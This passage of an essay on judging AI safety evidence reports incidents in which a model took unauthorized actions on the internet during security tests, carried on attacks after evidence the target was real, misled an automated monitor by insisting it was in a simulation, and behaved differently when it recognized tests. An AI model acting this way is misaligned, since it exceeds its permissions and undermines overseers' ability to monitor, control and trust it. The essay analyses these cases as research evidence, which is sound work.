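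An AI that can recognize a test would also make the feedback from experiments misleading. Suppose the models that behave best in tests are often the ones that have learned what testers want to see, and the verdicts are therefore right only 40% of the time. Under the formula, the 70% learner then scores 46% and the 60% learner scores 48%, so the better judge of models gets the lower mark. Feedback misled Hogarth's typhoid doctor in a similar way, since he grew more confident with every patient he infected.

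### Five break-ins

elspood expected few real examples, but researchers now have several of one kind, including the four break-ins that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Anthropic had reported three of them in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and found the fourth in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a fifth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported. In that one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a security test for which the institute had deliberately given it access.

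Even so, the feedback came slowly. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in, which came to light in August because staff were collecting transcripts to share with the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's interpretation of the evidence also changed. In July, it had described the three cases as closer to operational failures, since Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm but mostly carried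 on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even after these experiments, the researchers sometimes disagreed about what the results meant.

One of the models, an internal research model, realized that its target was real and called off its attack. But when Anthropic reran the model, it continued the attack in most of the runs, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck. Feedback from a real event can be as noisy as feedback from a poor judge, and researchers seldom get to rerun the event.

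The incidents also helped correct a decision about training, which is much closer to research judgment than spotting a break-in. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and little evidence that they helped. Anthropic chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between runs.

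Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of the model more exercises of this kind. The copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1 on a 1-to-10 scale of how far a model bends the evidence to suit itself, where lower is better. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause for the behavior. But a researcher who had argued for keeping the exercises would have learned that she was probably right, and few builder/breaker players ever get that much feedback.

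Mythos 5 also falls somewhere between a natural hazard and a deliberate adversary. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, so the model apparently wasn't working against the people watching it. But a model can evidently mislead a judge without trying to. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the transcript, the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor flagged about half when it couldn't read the model's reasoning.

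Anthropic published the full transcript, which would make a good exercise. A learner could read up to a certain point, estimate the probability that the model will stop if it gets clearer evidence that its target is real, and compare her estimate with the results of Anthropic's reruns. This would give her a scored forecast about a natural fault, but it would work only for people who hadn't already read about the case.

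A learner gets a less certain answer from simulated versions of the incident. In a simulation of the same kind of challenge, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the situation was fake, so the test can't show what they would have done in a real situation.

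### When nothing seems to go wrong

An incident shows that a model is unsafe, but a month without incidents is much harder to interpret. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months, during which nobody could have learned from it. In the company's report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

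Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would produce a reassuring result even if the risk were higher, that result can't confirm a researcher's judgment that the models are safe.

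Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone learning from the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring from more favorable evidence.

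An earlier warning of this kind came from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. It questioned whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough and said that some troubling behaviors might have gone undetected. An early version of that model was responsible for the January break-in, which nobody at Anthropic had noticed when the review was written. The reviewers may have had other behaviors in mind, but their doubt about the assessment looks justified.

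Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, finds the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so readers can form their own views before trusting anyone's conclusion.

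Learners could practice on such reports by reading the evidence first, writing down how likely they think it is that the model has a serious hidden fault, and then comparing their answer with the investigators'. This would get them used to weighing real evidence, which is much messier than a puzzle's. But for now, the comparison would mostly measure agreement with experts. A fault discovered later would show that a reassuring answer had been wrong, but a learner who had suspected a fault could never be sure there was none.
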